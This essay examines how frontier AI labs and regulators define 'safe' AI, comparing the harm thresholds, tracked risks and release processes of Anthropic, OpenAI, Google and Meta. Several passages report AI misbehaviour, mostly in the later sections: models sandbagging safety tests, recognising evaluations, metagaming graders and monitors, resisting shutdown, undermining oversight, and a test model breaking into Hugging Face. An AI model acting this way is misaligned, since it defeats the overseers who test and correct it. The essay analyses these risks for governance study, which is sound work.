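# Is avoiding catastrophe enough? How AI laboratories and regulators define safe AI

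## Necessary and sufficient conditions for calling an AI system safe

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known in the industry as frontier safety frameworks, on how they will keep those models from doing the gravest kinds of damage. California and the European Union now require such policies by law. Most of the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as weapons that could kill on a large scale, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Whether following a framework prevents catastrophe is a separate question from whether an AI system that causes no catastrophe is therefore safe. Even a good test for bioweapons knowledge does not help answer the second question.

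### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability alone, without a fixed computing threshold, because the boundary changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a model. Regulators have preferred to set a threshold for the computing used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

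A framework is a set of if-then promises. The company picks a few dangers and writes a threat model for each, which describes how a model could lead to the harm. For example, someone with basic scientific training might use a model's advice to make a biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will add stronger protections. Then it tests the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, monitoring of users, or tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). If the safeguards fall short, the company holds the model back. Not every company follows all of this pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve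 frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Some risk, called residual risk, remains after safeguards are in place. In older safety-critical industries, developers often have to defend this risk in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the practice to frontier AI and has developers document everything they did about residual risks. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

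METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted its own later that year. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 extended the commitment beyond a few American and British laboratories. The UK Government's press release from the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish frameworks that state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and in the extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". By late 2025 at least twelve companies had frameworks, more than double the number a year before, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

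California's SB 53 has since required every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. Under the EU AI Act, companies can sign a Code of Practice that commits them to define tiers of systemic risk by what their models can do. A developer in California that breaks its framework now also breaks the law, but companies in both places still set their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

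### The chain from a framework to a safe system

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot hold without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the standard theory, in which q is necessary for p, and p is sufficient for q, when "if p, then q" is true. For example, "if a restaurant meal is safe, it kills nobody" is true, so killing nobody is a necessary condition for a safe meal. The converse is false because a meal that kills nobody can still make half the diners ill for a week, so killing nobody is not a sufficient condition.

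Restaurants also have inspectors with checklists, which makes three things to keep apart: the kitchen passes the checklist, nobody dies, the food is safe. For AI the same three are:

- F: the developer meets its framework, or the law that requires one.
- N: the system causes no catastrophe.
- S: the system is safe.

Inferring S from F by way of N requires two claims, that F guarantees N and that N guarantees S. Hardly anybody disputes a third claim, that S requires N, since nobody would call a system safe after it had helped to kill thousands of people. But this claim doesn't support the inference, because it lets us infer N from S, not S from N.

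That F guarantees N is a claim about engineering and organisations. It fails if a catastrophe arrives by a route the framework does not cover, if testers underestimate the model, if a safeguard breaks, or if the company does not do what it promised. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a company's protections also work less well when its competitors do not adopt comparable ones. Because "guarantee" is a strong word, a sensible defender of frameworks would claim only that a company that meets its framework makes a catastrophe much less likely. This weaker claim is plausible, and evidence can support it or count against it.

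The claim that avoiding catastrophe is enough to make an AI system safe depends mostly on which harms count and how much of them people should have to tolerate. Better tests for weapons knowledge cannot establish it. A single system that never comes near a catastrophe but still does intolerable harm on a smaller scale would disprove it.

If this link failed, that would not quite settle how F relates to S, because a framework could also cover lesser harms and so reach S without relying on N. Cohere and NVIDIA have gone some way towards this by including unlawful discrimination among the risks in their frameworks, according to METR.

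N also needs refining, because it describes an outcome, while safety depends on probability. A cook who serves undercooked chicken for a year and poisons nobody has been lucky. A system with a very small risk of disaster may deserve to be called safe, even though nobody can promise that it will never cause one. N is better read as "the risk of a catastrophe stays low enough to tolerate". On that reading, S does require N, but "tolerate" still has to be defined.

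### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

Safety engineers have at least the form of an answer. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The definition has barely changed in decades. The first edition had "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 text treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

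This definition allows for some risk. ISO/IEC call the popular understanding of safety as the absence of all risk a mistake, and they discourage using "safety" as an adjective. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because a buyer might take "safety" as an assurance that nothing can go wrong.

Let H be the set of all harms that count, R(h) the risk of a particular harm h from the system, and T(h) the tolerable level of that risk. The system is safe if R(h) ≤ T(h) for every h in H. Let C be the subset of H that consists of catastrophes. N is the same condition applied only to harms in C. N is therefore necessary for S, because C is part of H, but it is not sufficient, because the risk of a harm outside C could still exceed its tolerable level.

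The notation treats each harm separately, but a measure against one risk can raise another, as ISO/IEC warn drafters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives an AI example. Training a model on human feedback to refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons can also make it more sycophantic, that is, readier to flatter users and agree with them. Work on N can therefore make S harder to reach. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept this trade-off, which may well be worthwhile.

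Applying the definition requires a list of harms, a way to measure risk, and someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. All three are difficult to establish for frontier AI.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This covers a burnt finger, which no catastrophe clause does. It does not obviously cover a wrongly refused loan or a leak of private messages, so even this broader definition may be too narrow for AI. The guide's procedure for deciding which harms to consider is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then every hazard that can arise. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards and found that the frameworks typically start instead from a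 preset list of catastrophic risks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as most valuable where a model adds risk beyond existing tools and where the effects on public safety could be severe. That seems defensible as a rule for choosing what to work on first, but it yields C, or part of C, while the definition of safety requires H.

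Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would shorten the list differently, by reserving "safety" for unintended harm and putting deliberate attacks under "security". They argue that the two call for different tools, since a checksum catches a message garbled by noise but is useless against a forger who can recompute it. The distinction is useful to engineers, but it fits the frameworks badly. Companies count malicious users among the chief dangers, so "safety" in these policies has a wider sense that includes misuse.

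Frontier AI differs most from older industries in how it measures risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists some of the limits those industries use. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly have no such figures and define their limits by what a model can do, using capability as a proxy for risk.

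This substitution loses information because capability shows that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as who is trying to cause it and what obstacles they face. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen poses less risk if users must pass identity checks than if anyone can download it for free. Ziosi and colleagues add that performance tests do not detect some risks at all, such as those to fundamental rights. They also note that many companies measure only the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds a little risk and the baseline rises with it, every comparison can look harmless while the total risk grows.

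Calling a system safe also requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", a vague phrase that aviation and nuclear regulators have turned into numbers. Under the Seoul commitments, AI companies set their own thresholds with input from, in the UK Government's words, "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Two years after the summit, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still found that companies' thresholds were often impossible to compare or audit.

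When an AI company sets the safety thresholds for its own releases, the company that gains from a release also decides how much risk everyone else will bear. The thresholds are not necessarily lax, and a cautious company might set stricter ones than the public would. But ISO/IEC Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on society's values, and a company's willingness to accept a risk is weak evidence of those values.

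### What a company says and what decides a release

A written definition may not be the one people use. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people take themselves to be applying, from the operative concept, which in fact determines how they apply a word to particular cases. The distinction comes from work on race and gender, where Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, argued that ordinary speakers' intuitions do not settle what terms like "race" and "gender" mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use it to argue that AI safety researchers often work with a narrower idea of their field than the one they profess.

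A restaurant inspector, for example, may sincerely believe that a safe kitchen is one whose food makes nobody ill. But if she closes a kitchen only when its refrigerator is too warm, then in practice she treats any kitchen with a cold enough refrigerator as safe.

Most companies openly acknowledge the limits of their frameworks, so a narrow definition of catastrophe doesn't show that a company denies other harms. Its manifest concept of safety, the one it states, may be very broad. Its release decisions show its operative concept, the one it applies in practice. Suppose a company will delay a model that crosses the threshold for help with bioweapons, but a bad result on how the model talks to suicidal teenagers goes into a report without changing any launch date. For that company, "safe to release" means "under the threshold, or adequately safeguarded", and acknowledging other harms doesn't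 affect what it releases.

A company's operative concept of safety can also be wider than its published one. A company whose framework mentions only weapons and cyberattacks might hold back a model because of some ordinary harm, under an internal policy that outsiders have never seen. To tell how the two concepts differ, outsiders need to know which results have stopped or delayed a launch and who had the authority to act on them. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks leave decision authority unclear. Without that information, an outsider can read the whole framework and still not know what the company means by "safe".

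## The harms that laboratory frameworks set out to prevent

A company's framework states which harms it has promised to guard against, whatever the company means by "safe" when it decides on a release. In the notation above, these harms make up C, the set of catastrophes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook) each define C differently, and OpenAI uses two definitions.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

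OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, which is below this threshold. OpenAI writes that it deliberately set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The first version, from December 2023, used the word "catastrophic" instead. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises that version as a plan to deal with "catastrophic AI risks".

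Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general figure for catastrophic harm. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. This is a little odd, since people also call a bridge collapse that kills forty a catastrophe, so readers must rely mostly on the examples to judge how severe a harm has to be. For one kind of danger, novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does give a benchmark of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. The pandemic killed millions, so this threshold is far above OpenAI's.

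Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe" harm and, since April 2026, also the lower level of "significant" harm in some areas. Its glossary defines terms such as "alert threshold" and "safety case" but neither adjective. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Its list of such outcomes includes some that result from serious crimes but are hardly comparable to a pandemic. One is "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through large-scale fraud and scams, including "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks winning a victim's trust before taking the money. Another is an attack that holds a company to ransom or steals its most valuable intellectual property.

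Outsiders can hold a company to a figure, but a figure can leave out some kinds of harm. If somebody used AI to seize power in a large country without bloodshed, OpenAI's definition would count only the economic damage, while Anthropic's "destabilization of global systems" could cover the seizure itself. The drawback of Anthropic's wording is that the company decides, case by case, what counts.

### OpenAI's second definition

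In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, that framework's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial harm. The comparison is rough, because the older definition counts grave injuries along with deaths and has no single-incident condition. Still, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 patients would exceed the newer threshold but fall well short of the older one.

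OpenAI acknowledges in the newer document that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Announcing the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework's practices may go further, but the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators covers smaller disasters.

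The lower bar for harm mostly doesn't bring lower capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The governance framework's middle tier for weapons repeats, almost word for word, the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which covers help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. Its top tier for cyberattacks likewise repeats the "Critical" threshold. A plausible reason is that capability is a weak predictor of the size of the harm. A model that can help a novice grow a known pathogen might contribute to 60 deaths or to 60,000, depending on the pathogen and on what the novice does with it.

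The older definition may not last in its present form. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI still cited the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold.

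eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes measures for containing and monitoring OpenAI's models during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework the company was developing for the safety documentation it thinks a training run should need before it continues. Both address where and when harm can happen more than how much harm counts as severe.

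The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Framework | Severity | Risk areas | Harms outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning, no general figure | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Left to the Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Left to the rest of the company's "safety stack" |
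| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | An incident response plan covers a broader range of safety incidents |
| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe" harm, and in some areas "significant" harm, no figures | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Left to other practices under Google's AI Principles |
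| Meta, version 2 | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible", no general figure | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Left to wider AI governance and "other safety and integrity processes" |

All four companies cover chemical and biological weapons and some form of AI that escapes or weakens human control. The industry calls AI "misaligned" when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which the other three cover. Its threshold for automated research is unusually broad, extending in principle to energy, robotics and weapons development, wherever very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

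### Five criteria that a risk must meet

A harm can be as large as OpenAI's definition requires and still stay off the list of capabilities that the company tracks most closely. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
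- Severe: the harm reaches the figures in the footnote.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost, with the tools of around 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so each additional one can only shorten the list or leave it unchanged. If each criterion independently let through 80 per cent of the candidate risks, about a third would meet all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real criteria overlap, so this only illustrates how quickly reasonable-looking conditions can shorten the list.

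Only the third criterion is about the size of the harm. The others can keep a threat off the tracked list however many people it could kill. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats off the list because the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The last reason is in effect a problem of measurement.

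The fifth criterion excludes harm that is both slow and repairable. Cigarettes would probably not meet it, since they kill over decades and people can stop smoking. An AI system that damaged its users' health or judgement just as gradually might take a toll far above OpenAI's figure without ever meeting the criterion, because people could have intervened at any point, even if nobody did.

Because the definition of "net new" includes the words "for that cost", a model that makes an old crime ten times cheaper can count as creating a new risk. The definition excludes harm that people could already cause just as easily and cheaply without AI.

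OpenAI puts some of the risks that fail its criteria into "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests, and it may later promote them. These include nuclear threats, the ability to act for long periods without human direction, the ability to survive and replicate while resisting shutdown, "sandbagging" (underperforming on safety tests), and the undermining of safeguards. Some already have practical consequences. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI lists two possible responses: finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

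OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta, whose list is the same except that it covers measurability under plausibility, by asking for a threat scenario that Meta can simulate. Meta also acknowledges more directly that its framework leaves out some catastrophes: "Some catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria", for instance because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them. Meta calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other processes.

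There is a good case for criteria of this kind. Meta says they make the framework workable, and a threshold can't trigger a safeguard if no test can detect when it has been crossed. The inference from F to N is a problem, however, because a company could follow its framework fully and still contribute to a disaster that it had considered and set aside as too slow or too hard to measure. This would be a gap in protection against catastrophe itself, regardless of how the framework treats lesser harms.

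### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of OpenAI's tracked categories until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it from a new version of the framework and said it would handle the risk elsewhere. It pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. It said it would keep investigating influence operations and studying how its models persuade people and form relationships with them, including the effects on emotional well-being. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, citing its support for state bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of content and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets technical standards for such labelling.

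OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It does not say which criterion they fail or how it reached that view. The reference to severe harm suggests that OpenAI judged the harm too small. Persuasion could equally fail the fifth criterion, since propaganda tends to work slowly and other people can answer it, or be excluded because it is difficult to measure how far a model shifts opinion outside a laboratory.

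OpenAI began covering the risk again thirteen months later because of legal requirements. The governance framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four risk areas. OpenAI treats it more lightly than the other three. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is still developing an approach to manipulation and has set no tiers for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release will often work better than testing before release. This may well be right, because an influence campaign consists of many messages that look harmless individually.

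Google also calls its work on manipulation exploratory but does set a threshold. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google says that such harm develops more slowly than other kinds and that society can defend itself, so it concludes that the risk does not justify very costly security for the model's weights. Under OpenAI's criteria, these two points would be grounds for not tracking the capability at all. Neither Anthropic nor Meta lists manipulation as a separate risk area.

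### Google's lower thresholds

Google's framework used to rely only on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra protections might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (two so far) for harm that is "significant but not severe".

One category of harm involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the tracked level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do "significant" harm. The critical level involves the same kind of people but "severe" harm. A chemical attack on a single building might fall under the lower level, but without definitions of the two terms an outsider can only guess.

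The other threshold concerns models that might escape human control. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from risky uses inside the company as well as public ones.

Google applies a lighter version of its usual process to both levels. It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but it requires a full safety case only at the critical levels. Google has not yet set a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it says it may add more tracked levels.

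In the earlier notation, Google has moved the lower edge of C down in two areas. This brings C closer to H, the full set of harms that count, but only by adding less severe harms of the same kinds. A smaller chemical attack is now in scope, but a chatbot that encourages an eating disorder is still outside it, because none of Google's levels covers that kind of harm.

### What the companies claim about safety

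None of the four laboratories claims that preventing catastrophe is enough. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important". OpenAI notes alongside its definition of severe harm that its other safety work covers many less severe harms. Google and Meta say their frameworks complement wider programmes. Taken at their word, all four understand safety as much broader than preventing catastrophe.

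Some laboratories come closer to claiming that avoiding these harms is enough. Google says a model that reaches none of its levels poses "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". Meta considers a model in its lowest risk class "safe for broad deployment" without specific mitigations for the scenarios it lists. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety advisers review the reports on a model and recommend whether it is "safe enough to deploy".

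These claims are narrower in context, since Meta's applies only to the listed scenarios and Google's depends on the model being unable to contribute much to significant or severe harm. The chatbot that encourages an eating disorder would pass both tests, and its developer would have to catch it some other way. Google says that other considerations *may* lead to stricter measures than the framework specifies, and Meta says that final decisions *may* take additional factors into account, but neither statement requires the company to do anything about such a chatbot.

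The companies are also cautious about claiming that their frameworks prevent catastrophe. Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Google expects some of its protections to be effective for society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic has gone furthest, changing its commitments for this reason. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore expects that following its own framework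 may not be enough to keep catastrophic risk low.

Anthropic also weighs benefits. The Risk Reports it publishes under the policy are meant to explain whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify the risks. A company could decide that even a fairly large risk is worth taking, and a reader who saw only that conclusion might think the company had found the risk to be small.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document meant to shape the model's character and conduct, gives "safe" yet another meaning. A safe model is one that does not undermine human oversight of AI. Google's tracked level for stealth and OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards cover the same danger, but only as one risk among several. The constitution's definition describes how a model behaves towards the people responsible for it and leaves open how much harm it does to anyone else. A model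 that never resists correction is safe in this sense even if it gives thousands of patients the wrong dose of a medicine before anybody notices, though it should be easier to correct once somebody does.

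## How a capability test becomes a decision to release a model

A company applies a definition of severe harm to a model through a series of inferences. It imagines a disaster, identifies the skills that would make it possible, and chooses a test for those skills. It then uses the test score to judge what the model can do, and considers that finding together with the available safeguards to decide whether to release it. OpenAI describes each step in its Preparedness Framework, and in September 2026 it released the first model it had placed at the framework's highest level.

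### From a threat model to a test score

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is based on a threat model in which the attacker is a novice who lacks the know-how to turn a known pathogen into a weapon. OpenAI treats the threshold as sufficient to catch the danger, but this is true only if a lack of know-how is what stops attackers and real attacks would resemble the ones its experts imagined. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat models.

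Testers can't ask a novice to build a weapon, so they use indirect tests. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached the threshold. If the model scores lower, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, or tests by an outside organisation.

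A stand-in test can overstate or understate a model's capability. A model might answer every written question about growing bacteria and still be little use to someone whose cultures keep dying for reasons they can't describe. Another might do badly on the questions but spot the problem from a photograph. A mistaken finding can also affect later models, because OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models it derives from one below the High threshold, for instance by compressing it, unless it has reason to think capability has risen significantly.

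### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a well-defended computer even once, testers know that it can. A failure is weaker evidence, because they may have worded the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too early, and a determined criminal may do better. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" of what the model can do.

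A negative test result can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose testers start out thinking there is a one in two chance that a model has the skill. Their test detects the skill four times out of five when it is there and never gives a false alarm, so a positive result settles the question. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the skill is still one in six (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If poor prompting halves the detection rate, the chance is three in eight (0.3 ÷ 0.8), not far below the one in two they started with.

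*What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, and that nobody should rely on them as the main way of keeping AI safe. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Companies can act without waiting for proof. OpenAI, for example, starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. This helps when a model is near the threshold, but not when testers wrongly place it far below, because nobody would then have a reason to start.

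Positive results can also be inconclusive when the test is only a stand-in. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. In such cases it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it says its uncertainty leaves it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

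Test results are also harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. But a model that suspects a test could hide a skill, which would lower the detection rate in the example above, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

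The damage is probably worse for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. Testers can sometimes bring out a hidden skill with better prompts or further training. But if a model always acts as though someone might be checking, they have no obvious way to observe how it acts otherwise. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a model might break a rule in a scenario it treats as fiction and keep the same rule in real work.

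OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related behaviour, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI measures this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so the count leaves out any metagaming that the model does not write down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

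### From safeguards to a release

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the next question is whether anyone could use it to do severe harm despite the safeguards. OpenAI lists the plausible routes to harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure whether they work. It treats malicious users and model misalignment as separate routes. For malicious users, it might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch users who get past the refusals, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it might argue that the model's values are sound, that the model follows instructions reliably, or that it cannot act on the outside world.

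The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report with an estimate of the residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then decides whether it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If so, the group recommends release. Otherwise it can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. Google also leaves important approvals to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

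At this step, the decision depends on the confidence of a group of executives. The framework sets no probability above which they must decide against release, so two careful committees could read the same report and disagree without either breaking a rule.

Missing numbers of this kind also lowered companies' scores in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate. The criteria came from risk management in older safety-critical industries and covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure written policies, some of which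 have changed since, and a company may act more carefully than it writes. Still, they show that most of the gap between the frameworks and the older industries' standard is in things that companies could write down.

### Astra at the Critical threshold

The stricter safeguards attached to a Critical rating for cybersecurity were theoretical until OpenAI confirmed that rating for Astra on 1 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). A model qualifies for the rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

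The rating was based on attacks that Astra built, which are much more direct evidence than answers to exam questions. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In sessions led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

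These demonstrate the dangerous act itself, so they avoid most of the problems with stand-ins. OpenAI still had to generalise, because a browser, its engine and an operating system are fewer than "many" critical systems, and it erred on the side of caution.

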